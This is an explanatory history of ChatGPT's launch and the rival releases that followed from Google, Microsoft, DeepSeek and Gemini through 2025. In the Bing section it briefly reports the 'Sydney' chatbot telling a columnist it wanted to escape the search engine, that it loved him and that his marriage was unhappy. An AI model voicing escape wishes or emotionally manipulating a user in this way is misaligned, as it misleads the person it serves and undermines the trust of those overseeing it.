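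The product around this model was a free web page with a text box, open to anyone with an OpenAI account. ChatGPT also took account of what the user had written earlier in the conversation. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user asks for help with some code, ChatGPT asks whether this is all of it, and the user replies "just part of it". Programmers could get the same effect from an older model, but they had to write software that sent it the whole conversation again with every new message.

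For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who worked on ChatGPT, and they said that little about it was new. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the project, said the models didn't differ much in raw ability on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who ran the team working to make AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year.

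The tuning still made a difference that benchmarks could miss, because benchmarks consist of well-posed questions and members of the public often ask questions that aren't. OpenAI's announcement shows how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded when asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose the example, so it isn't a fair sample of either model, but it illustrates what Schulman meant when he told Heaven that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent".

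Leike's "almost a year" also needs a qualification. On November 28, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave developers text-davinci-003, a new GPT-3.5 model. An analysis by the company Scale, quoted in VentureBeat (2022), found that this model used reinforcement learning from human feedback, while its predecessor on the API had used only simpler tuning. So for most of 2022, developers could buy the underlying ability but not a version that OpenAI had tuned as thoroughly as ChatGPT.

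ChatGPT was almost all packaging, if packaging includes tuning. Some of that packaging took skill and a great deal of human labor. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect. But other labs, including Anthropic and DeepMind, were already using human feedback, so they could have followed OpenAI without first making a scientific discovery.

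### How OpenAI decided to release it

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the chatbot to WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that could search the internet and write answers. The team liked its conversational format and tried something similar with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that testers didn't take to the chatbot as the company had hoped because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them.

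In mid-November, OpenAI told its staff to get the general chatbot ready for release in two weeks. The order confused some of them because they had been working all year toward GPT-4, a far better model that OpenAI planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a February 2023 New York Times column, gives the fullest account of the reasons. According to people with knowledge of the company, some executives worried that a rival would upstage OpenAI by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. The executives also thought public feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one.

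People who worked on the launch remember it somewhat differently. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4 or something more polished, and that Schulman had the deciding vote. Schulman and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. Forbes, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI changed course after the expert chatbots failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom. OpenAI was also raising money at the time. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the launch to the fundraising, and that OpenAI called the timing a coincidence.

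These motives don't exclude one another. The evidence for the competitive motive is anonymous, and OpenAI declined to comment on the column, but several insiders described that motive within three months of the launch, when the company had no obvious reason to want the story told. If they were right, OpenAI brought its first chatbot forward by a few months to preempt what it thought rivals might do. The column doesn't say which rivals the executives had in mind. At least one lab, Anthropic, had a chatbot ready but had decided to hold it back to avoid a race.

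The accounts also differ on smaller points. They give the length of the final sprint as two weeks, 13 days or ten days, with the last figure coming from *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's interview with the product's head, Nick Turley. Brockman remembered lukewarm testers, while Schulman told Heaven that testers had formed a good impression and Fedus said that the private trial gave the team confidence. Figures in The Verge could support either memory. OpenAI shared the prototype with about 50 friends and relatives of the staff, and Fedus recalled that about 10% of them, or around five people, used it every day. Two of those daily users, both startup founders, kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day.

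The team spent much of the sprint on red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. According to The Verge, most of the product was finished by then but nobody had tested its security, and the staff gave up their Thanksgiving plans to test it. Leike told Heaven that everyone at OpenAI tried to break the model, as did outside groups.

Still, OpenAI held ChatGPT to the standard it had set for earlier models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team didn't see it as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already available. Schulman said that ChatGPT had been a bit more factual and safe than other models in limited tests, and that this was enough to go ahead. That test is sensible for a product with a similar number of users, but a model that is slightly safer per conversation could still cause more harm overall if it has a hundred times as many conversations. Agarwal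 said afterward that problems the team already knew about had become critical because ChatGPT was so popular.

### A million users in five days

OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a few tweets from Altman, and called it a "low-key research preview". According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realize it had come out. Others had started a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

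The Verge gives a slightly different account, in which staff guessed in a Slack poll and most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, and colleagues replied that this was wildly optimistic. There may have been two polls, or people may remember the same one differently. In both accounts, nearly everyone was wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days. Kahn points out that Facebook took ten months to reach a million. GPT-3 had taken about two years, but that comparison exaggerates how much faster ChatGPT grew, because OpenAI let in only developers it had selected for about the first 17 months.

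Later figures are less certain. Two people with knowledge of the numbers told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*, attributes the more famous figure of 100 million to the analytics firm Similarweb. UBS analysts wrote at the time that they couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the insiders more, since Similarweb estimates traffic from data that some browser extensions collect. The two numbers may also measure different things, as one person can visit a website from several devices or without signing up. Even 30 million would be extraordinary, since Instagram needed nearly a year to reach 10 million, according to the same column.

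In December, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users, and Altman asked him to delete the tweet, saying it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. People familiar with his views said he worried about a backlash from regulators and inflated expectations for later models. Keeping quiet would also have given rivals less information about the size of the market, but there is no evidence that he considered this, and social media was already full of ChatGPT screenshots.

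### Why the API had attracted less attention

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had offered its language models to programmers, who paid by the amount of text they used. Heaven notes that OpenAI hadn't pitched the earlier versions to the public. Someone who wanted help with a difficult letter had to know the models existed, open a developer account and phrase the request in a way that worked, or else find an app built on one.

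People did use such apps. In March 2021, GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to a company blog post that Thompson quotes. But most readers were presumably using another company's writing tool or game and had no reason to know which model was behind it. Because demand was spread over many small products, a rival lab could not easily measure the total.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to developers in the same week as ChatGPT, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. Both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI had tuned both with human feedback. The release of text-davinci-003 came with an email to developers about better writing and longer answers, while ChatGPT crashed within hours of its launch. ChatGPT had extra training on dialogue, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the chat window and the price. But it makes it hard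 to argue that the public was responding to a more powerful model.

Free access also let people try ChatGPT as soon as they heard of it. Rachitsky lists the lack of a waitlist among the accidental decisions that turned out to matter. Schulman recalled his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the days after the launch, and anyone who saw one could make their own. A chat is usually easier to show to other people than the output of an API.

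### Why its makers misjudged demand

Knowing the technology so well seems to have made OpenAI's staff worse at predicting the public's reaction. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes. They were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which they had been testing for months and expected to cause the real excitement. Most of the public had nothing to compare it with except, at most, a phone's voice assistant. Agarwal told Heaven that people who constantly work on these models forget how surprising they can be to everyone else.

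The evidence OpenAI had also wrongly suggested that ChatGPT would attract little interest. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022 and got almost no reaction. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months before ChatGPT's launch. The 50 testers could say how much they liked the product, but the group was too small to show how fast it would spread among strangers, which OpenAI could learn only by releasing it.

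Some people did expect more. On launch day Altman tweeted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal", though he later said he had expected about a tenth of the response. Turley told The Verge that if he had known how big the response would be, he would certainly not have wanted to ship ChatGPT just before a holiday. Three months after the launch, Leike still couldn't explain why it had spread so quickly, telling Heaven, "We don't know." ChatGPT differed from earlier models in many ways at once, so any explanation that mainly credits one of them is partly guesswork.

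### Galactica, two weeks earlier

Meta's experience shows that putting a language model on a public web page was not enough to start a competitive race. In mid-November 2022, Meta released a demo of Galactica, a model trained on data including 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta promoted it as able to summarize academic literature, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon found that it produced text that sounded scientific but was false and sometimes offensive. Meta took the demo down on November 17, after three days. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* adds that the code remained publicly available and that Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the public's reaction.

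Three releases in about two weeks can be set side by side:

| | Galactica | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Intended users | Scientists | Programmers | Anyone |
| Form | Public web demonstration | Paid API | Free chat window |
| How the company presented it | A tool for scientific work | A better model for developers | An early demo with known faults |
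| Response | Outcry, withdrawn after three days | No comparable rush of users | A million users in five days |

ChatGPT, like Galactica, made things up. Its first users got it to write a story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked who needed Galactica now. But OpenAI had listed false answers first among ChatGPT's limitations, and Altman called it "very much a research release". False answers are a more serious flaw in a product presented as a way to summarize the scientific literature than in one presented as a chatbot. Scientists are also unusually good at spotting errors in their own fields, while people who want a poem or a recipe may not mind a few errors.

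ChatGPT was also probably the better product for most people. OpenAI had spent months training it to converse and to refuse some requests. On launch day, a VentureBeat reporter who had read that Galactica produced antisemitic text asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes and was pleased to find that it had some safeguards.

Galactica was online for three days, which is too short to show how popular it might have become, and Meta could have left it up. But a large company with a reputation to protect had more to lose from each bad answer than OpenAI, a startup of about 300 people that few members of the public had heard of. Google had the same concern about LaMDA. Galactica's failure strengthened the case for waiting inside OpenAI, and in the last two weeks of November anyone at another lab who opposed releasing a chatbot could have cited it too.

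## How Google and Microsoft responded to ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, Google was keeping its chatbot LaMDA from the public, and Microsoft was planning a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. By the end of March 2023, both had released chatbots despite objections from some of their staff. Reporters obtained memos, recordings and screenshots from inside both companies. These help show which plans ChatGPT changed and which were already under way.

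### Google reverses course

At a company-wide meeting in mid-December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean said Google wanted to put language models into real products, but it was "super important we get this right".

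Pichai had probably already ordered Google to hurry when executives told staff about the need for caution. On a Friday shortly before Christmas, according to the New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told his staff to redo their slides for a product safety meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives. Pichai now wanted a slate of AI products immediately, and the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. If the newspaper was counting from ChatGPT's release, that Friday was December 9, the week before the call for caution.

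Later that month the Times reported that Google was in a "code red", citing a memo and audio recordings. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reports that Google reassigned people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products until a conference in May. Pichai later denied declaring a code red, according to *Google is now the best at AI*, but CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* quotes an internal memo telling the LaMDA team to work on a response to ChatGPT and that this work "takes precedence over other projects".

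In January 2023 Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing possible harms, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. It also asked its cofounders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019, to help with strategy, according to Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023).

By then, Google employees were testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard, which used LaMDA. In one comparison CNBC saw, LaMDA correctly counted seven people in a riddle where ChatGPT counted five. But when a tester asked Apprentice Bard about layoffs, it said Google's share price had risen 70% since January 2022, though the shares fell sharply that year.

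Google announced the chatbot, now called Bard, on February 6. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that only "trusted testers" could use it at first and that the public would get it within weeks. Microsoft was due to present its own chatbot the next day, and Peers thought the timing was "surely no coincidence" in *What Google’s AI Catch-Up Reveals*. Tercek points out in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Google's public demonstration included a wrong answer that a Google search would have caught. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion, or 9% of its market value, in a day.

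Despite the embarrassment, Google opened Bard to some members of the public on March 21 and merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April. In May it said it would add generative AI to its search engine, which was handling more than 8.5 billion searches a day (WUSF, 2023). That month Pichai also wrote in the Financial Times that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters" (quoted by PYMNTS).

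### Bing and "Sydney"

On February 7, Microsoft showed nearly 100 journalists and analysts a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology in its search engine, Bing. People could ask questions in conversation and get direct answers. Oreskovic (2023) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called this a "new paradigm" in search. The chatbot used an unreleased version of GPT-4.

A limited group of people had access to Microsoft's chatbot at first, including the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. During a long exchange, it told him that its name was Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for it, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also described Roose as "not happily married" (Fortune, 2023).

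Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns because the strangest replies came late in long conversations, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. It also capped daily turns, and Neowin notes that it later relaxed the limits. The caps were crude, but they show that a company that still controls its product can quickly remove some of the risk after release.

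Windows Central found that Microsoft had already tested the chatbot publicly in India in November 2022 and that users there had complained about similar behavior. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, and that what it learned had informed the new Bing.

More about the Indian tests emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to court. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents for later models. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the tests and later confirmed it,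 according to Madhyamam. If Campbell was describing the November test, Microsoft skipped the review before ChatGPT's success could have pressured it.

Rivalry with ChatGPT may still have affected the February launch. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI advised Microsoft to train the model further before adding it to Bing. According to the same report, as relayed by The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder". The sources were anonymous, and the story of the warning makes OpenAI look good. But the employees' worry implies that the new Bing was already in development.

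### Why waiting became expensive for Google

By keeping its chatbot in the lab, Google had protected its income from search ads, which a chatbot could not yet match. Google handled 93% of the world's web searches, according to Fortune (2023), and it lost little by waiting as long as no rival offered the public a good chatbot.

A rival's launch can change whether a search company gains by releasing its own chatbot. Suppose the company earns 100 a month, and a popular chatbot, whoever makes it, will draw away searches worth 10. If the company has its own chatbot, it will earn 4 from the people who switch. Before anyone has launched, releasing a chatbot would lower the company's monthly income by 6, from 100 to 94. After a rival has launched, releasing one would raise it by 4, from 90 to 94.

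Testing becomes more expensive in the same way. Before the rival's launch, each extra month of testing also delayed a loss of 6. Afterward, each extra month costs 4, so the company should keep testing only while another month reduces the expected damage by more than 4. This monthly cost rises with demand. If chatbots draw away searches worth 50 and the company could earn back 20, a month of testing costs 20.

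Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind cofounder who left Google in 2022, gave a similar account in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from May 2023. He said that Google's leaders hadn't really been cautious but "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams". He had just launched a competing chatbot, so he wasn't neutral. Google also had reason to fear embarrassment, because in 2015 its Photos service had labeled images of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas".

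ChatGPT may have made mistakes less damaging for companies by getting the public used to them. Google's leaders decided that people might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment", according to employees quoted in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal. Alphabet's $100 billion fall in market value suggests that investors were less forgiving, though they may have been reacting to signs that Google was behind. Google kept going after the fall, so its leaders must have thought that waiting would be worse.

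Waiting also hurt Google in other ways. The Post reported that many of its top AI researchers had left for startups, partly out of frustration that Google hadn't put chatbots into search. In April 2023, Samsung was reportedly considering making Bing the default search engine on its devices, which would have moved users away from Google without any action on their part.

In an internal email in March, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that the first company to introduce a product in such a period "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and that the difference could be a matter of weeks. Google's later recovery counts against this view. By May 2026, 900 million people regularly used its chatbot Gemini, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). But Google could promote Gemini through products that billions of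 people already used, an advantage that a late startup would not have had.

### What the safety reviewers said

Most of what is known about the internal reviews comes from two investigations in April 2023. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers. The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former Google and Microsoft employees for an article reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some people may have talked to both news organizations. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group, appears in both articles because her team reviewed Bard.

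| What happened | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google employees testing Bard called it "a pathological liar" and reported dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving | Screenshots of an internal discussion | Google said responsible AI remained a top priority |
| Walker told the review council that releasing AI was "the company priority" | A recording of Gennai, who was at the meeting, describing it to her staff | Gennai said some executives had promised to maintain safety standards |
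| Two reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release, and Gennai took that out of their report and played down the risks | Two anonymous people | Gennai said she had corrected mistakes and added risks |
| Microsoft ethicists warned in 2022 that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking | Documents the ethicists wrote | Microsoft said it had limited the release and built filters |
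| Ethics experts working on Bing could not find out what data OpenAI had used | Three anonymous people | Microsoft said key people had access to the data |

The most serious allegation, that Gennai watered down the report on Bard, rests on anonymous testimony. Gennai told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to release Bard, because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited launch. So even by her account, two reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready, and they had no formal way to object because it was called an experiment. Neither the original nor the edited report is public, so outsiders can't check whether she softened the warnings.

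Google also lowered some of its standards openly, at least inside the company. Before release, it scores products on their readiness in several categories. In December Gennai told her group that a product might need only 80% or 85% on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Child safety still required 100%. Google cut its safety effort selectively, keeping the strictest standard where a failure would probably have damaged the company most. The worked example of months of testing simplifies this by treating safety effort as a single quantity.

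Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company's checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. In early 2023 Google circulated about 20 policy priorities for Bard, which one employee described to the Post as "reasonably clear and relatively robust". Other employees thought the scores were mostly for show. Bloomberg also heard that most ethics reviews at Google were voluntary, so the process ChatGPT disrupted had not been especially strict.

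Both companies lost ethics staff during these months. Google's responsible AI team lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance. Microsoft laid off what remained of its Ethics and Society team in mid-March, though it said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. But it had already moved most of the team to other groups in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

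### New limits on publishing research

In February 2023 Dean told Google's research division, which had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, that it could now publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to the Post. A Google paper had introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models.

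People who worked on language models had already noticed tighter rules in December, after the code red. One former researcher described repeated, intense reviews by senior staff. Many employees welcomed Dean's announcement, but some researchers left over the restrictions, and others feared that competitors would publish the same discoveries first.

Google had blocked papers before, for other reasons. In 2020 it stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its leading AI ethics researchers, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a critical paper on the models' security and privacy risks. Both papers could have embarrassed the company. Dean's rule also covered papers that were a concern only because they might help a competitor.

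Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google laid off that January, explained in a blog post that publishing helps the whole field grow, which suits a company that expects to gain from the growth. In "wartime mode", he wrote, it also matters how large a share competitors get. Google kept the policy after the emergency and, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, later imposed a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic.

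### Did ChatGPT cause the race?

Microsoft presented the new Bing 69 days after ChatGPT's release, and Google opened Bard to the public after 111 days. Anthropic also released Claude in March 2023. By comparison, Google's first Android phone followed the iPhone by 21 months. As a rule of thumb, launches this close together suggest that the market was already ripe. Other evidence supports this. Google and Anthropic had been holding back chatbots, and The Decoder reported in early 2023 that DeepMind's Sparrow was about to enter beta testing.

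But the rule is unreliable here, because everyone could see how popular ChatGPT was. The technology was ready, but Google had been waiting to protect its reputation and ad income, and Anthropic had been waiting to avoid starting a race. ChatGPT weakened both companies' reasons for waiting, so the short interval doesn't show that either would have released a chatbot soon without it.

Microsoft, by contrast, was planning a chatbot before ChatGPT launched. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and by about May 2022 its ethicists were objecting to the planned chatbot. That summer Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model, asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English letters. "It worked like a charm," he said later. He then pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt AI. *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (Meyer, 2023) credits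 the company with starting the contest. But the order of events suggests that ChatGPT prompted Google's response, since Pichai changed the company's plans about two months before Microsoft presented the new Bing.

Without ChatGPT, Google would probably have faced a similar shock a few months later, because OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 and Microsoft was building Bing on the same model. This assumes the later products would have been as popular. If the public had first met this technology as Sydney, through a limited preview, the reception might have been more like Galactica's, and the people at Google who wanted to wait would have had a stronger argument.

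ChatGPT was the main cause of the change in Google's product focus, since it was given as the reason in the memo to the LaMDA team. It was also the main cause of the publicity, because tens of millions of people tried it before they could use any competitor. Dean also attributed Google's new secrecy to ChatGPT, though only anonymous sources have reported his explanation.

The case for ChatGPT's influence is weakest for total investment. The computing power labs used to train their largest models had been growing several-fold each year since long before 2022. World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money*, a reprint of another New York Times article, describes "ferocious competition" to control AI in the years before ChatGPT. Venture capital investment in generative AI had grown 425% since 2020, reaching $2.1 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data cited by ITPro.

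Investment jumped soon after the launch. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, nearly five times the total venture capital invested in generative AI the year before. Meyer (2023) reported that the median valuation of generative AI startups before new funding rose from $42.5 million in 2022 to $90 million in early 2023, though the later figure came from only nine deals. OpenAI was already raising money before it released ChatGPT, so the launch can't explain why OpenAI wanted Microsoft's investment, but may well have improved the terms.

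## DeepSeek's app and Google's Gemini in 2025

OpenAI declared an emergency at least twice in 2025, first over a free app from the Chinese startup DeepSeek and then over Google's Gemini. By the start of that year, every large AI lab already knew that hundreds of millions of people wanted a chatbot. The alarm over these later launches suggests that ChatGPT had also worried its rivals for reasons other than the size of the market it revealed.

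### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which makes them slower but better at math and programming. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. ChatGPT users had to pay for o1 and saw only a summary of its reasoning.

DeepSeek said R1 performed about as well as o1. Anyone could chat with it for free and read its reasoning in full, and developers paid about a twenty-seventh as much for it as for o1. VentureBeat reported that o1 cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $60 per million produced. R1 cost $0.55 and $2.19. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a license that lets anyone copy, change or sell it.

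R1 was a new model rather than a repackaged old one, but part of the work was tuning it for users. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, that reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages such as English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers and keep it to one language. It then added training on ordinary writing and a final round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

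### Old news that moved the market

Much of what made DeepSeek famous had been public for weeks. In November 2024 the company had released a free web preview of R1, limited to 50 messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article published at the time, noted that the R1 preview matched a preview of o1 on several math and problem-solving tests and, unlike o1, showed its reasoning. In December DeepSeek wrote that training V3, the model it built R1 from, had taken less than $6 million of computing power, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI chief Altman says DeepSeek’s R1 model ‘impressive’* (2025).

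The alarm began only after DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's App Store, over the weekend of January 25. On Monday, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, fell about 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of the company's market value. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* attributed the turmoil to the app's popularity, which seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power.

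Investors could have read the $6 million figure a month earlier, and the download chart contained no information about training costs, so the app probably just drew their attention to the figure. The figure was also narrower than it sounded, since it covered only the computing costs for V3.

### How OpenAI responded

That Monday night, Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would deliver much better models. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reported that he added, "we will pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) described the release in the context of DeepSeek's launch.

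OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed o3-mini's release date in response to R1. Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* notes that in December Altman had promised the model for "around the end of January". On January 17, three days before R1 came out, he said it would ship in a couple of weeks. Altman didn't name the releases he meant to bring forward.

DeepSeek more likely affected the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini. Free users could try it, their first access to an OpenAI reasoning model in ChatGPT, and many paying users could send 150 messages a day, up from 50 with its predecessor. Altman had announced the free access on January 23, after R1's release but before the app topped the chart. Microsoft also made o1 free in its Copilot assistant that week. OpenAI could have planned to give free users a reasoning model anyway, but it had charged for such models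 since September and began offering one for free within two weeks of DeepSeek doing so.

On February 6, OpenAI began showing users a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. Labs have a commercial reason to hide the raw text, because competitors can train models on it. But once people could read R1's reasoning for free, hiding o3-mini's made OpenAI's product look worse.

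### Price, open weights and rivalry with China

DeepSeek offered several things at once, so it isn't obvious which of them OpenAI was responding to. The November preview helps a little. It was free and showed its reasoning, but it had a daily limit, ran on an unfinished model and had no published weights, and few people outside the field noticed it. Free access and visible reasoning were therefore not enough on their own to attract wide attention.

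The low price for developers can't explain much of the app's success, because people who use a free app never see what developers pay. That price mattered more to investors and to companies building their own products. OpenAI made its quickest changes to ChatGPT, where it charged ordinary users for something DeepSeek gave them for free.

R1's open weights made the model harder for competitors to outlast, because other companies could keep running it on their own machines even if DeepSeek raised its prices or shut down. OpenAI was slower to respond to this. On January 31, Altman wrote on Reddit that the company needed a different open-source strategy, but that this wasn't its top priority. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

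National rivalry drew politicians in. President Trump called DeepSeek's model "a wakeup call for our industries", as quoted in Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). A free app from California probably wouldn't have prompted that remark. OpenAI's response didn't depend on DeepSeek being Chinese, though, since the company reacted even more strongly to Google ten months later.

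### Nano Banana and Gemini 3

In late August 2025, Google added an image editor to Gemini, officially named Gemini 2.5 Flash Image but better known as Nano Banana. Users uploaded a photo and typed the change they wanted, such as a new background or hairstyle, and many turned themselves or their pets into toy figurines. Google vice president Josh Woodward said in a post, which ForkLog reproduced, that Gemini had gained more than 23 million first-time users, 13 million of them in the previous four days. On September 12, Gemini replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart, according to *Gemini overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*.

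The market for AI image generators existed before Nano Banana. ChatGPT's own image generator had gone viral in March, when people used it to redraw their photos in the style of Japanese animation. OpenAI could see in September that millions of people would download a competitor's app for a better version of something ChatGPT already did. In October its executives declared a "code orange" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's growth, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

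Google released Gemini 3, its new main model, on November 18. It went to the top of LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, wrote that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years but was "not going back" after two hours with Gemini 3. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* quotes his post and reports that Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

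Google could also put its model in front of people who had never looked for a chatbot. It had nine products with more than a billion users each, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). The economist Ajay Agrawal says in the article that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into everything. Microsoft had used the same advantage against Netscape.

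### What the "code red" changed

On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, the term Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Reports on the memo and on the weeks that followed show what happened to OpenAI's main projects:

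| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Postponed |
| AI agents for shopping and health | Postponed |
| Pulse, a personal assistant | Postponed |
| Sora, a video generator | Altman told staff to pause it for eight weeks |
| ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization | Given priority |
| Image generation | Given priority; a new model came out on December 16 |
| GPT-5.2, a new main model | Released on December 11, probably earlier than planned |
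| "Adult mode" for ChatGPT | Slipped from December to early 2026 |

The delay to advertising is the most surprising part of OpenAI's response, because the company had committed up to $1.4 trillion to data centers and chips and needed new income. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) notes that ads could have pushed users toward other chatbots. Although competition makes a firm launch sooner in the preemption game, here it made OpenAI hold back a product that would have earned money but made ChatGPT less pleasant to use.

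The memo also pulled resources away from longer-term research. Some of OpenAI's researchers wanted to focus on reaching artificial general intelligence, while its product and finance chiefs wanted to spend more on the chatbot that hundreds of millions of people were using. Altman sided with the chiefs, at least for a while. Competing for users can therefore slow some work on capability if both draw on the same staff and computing power.

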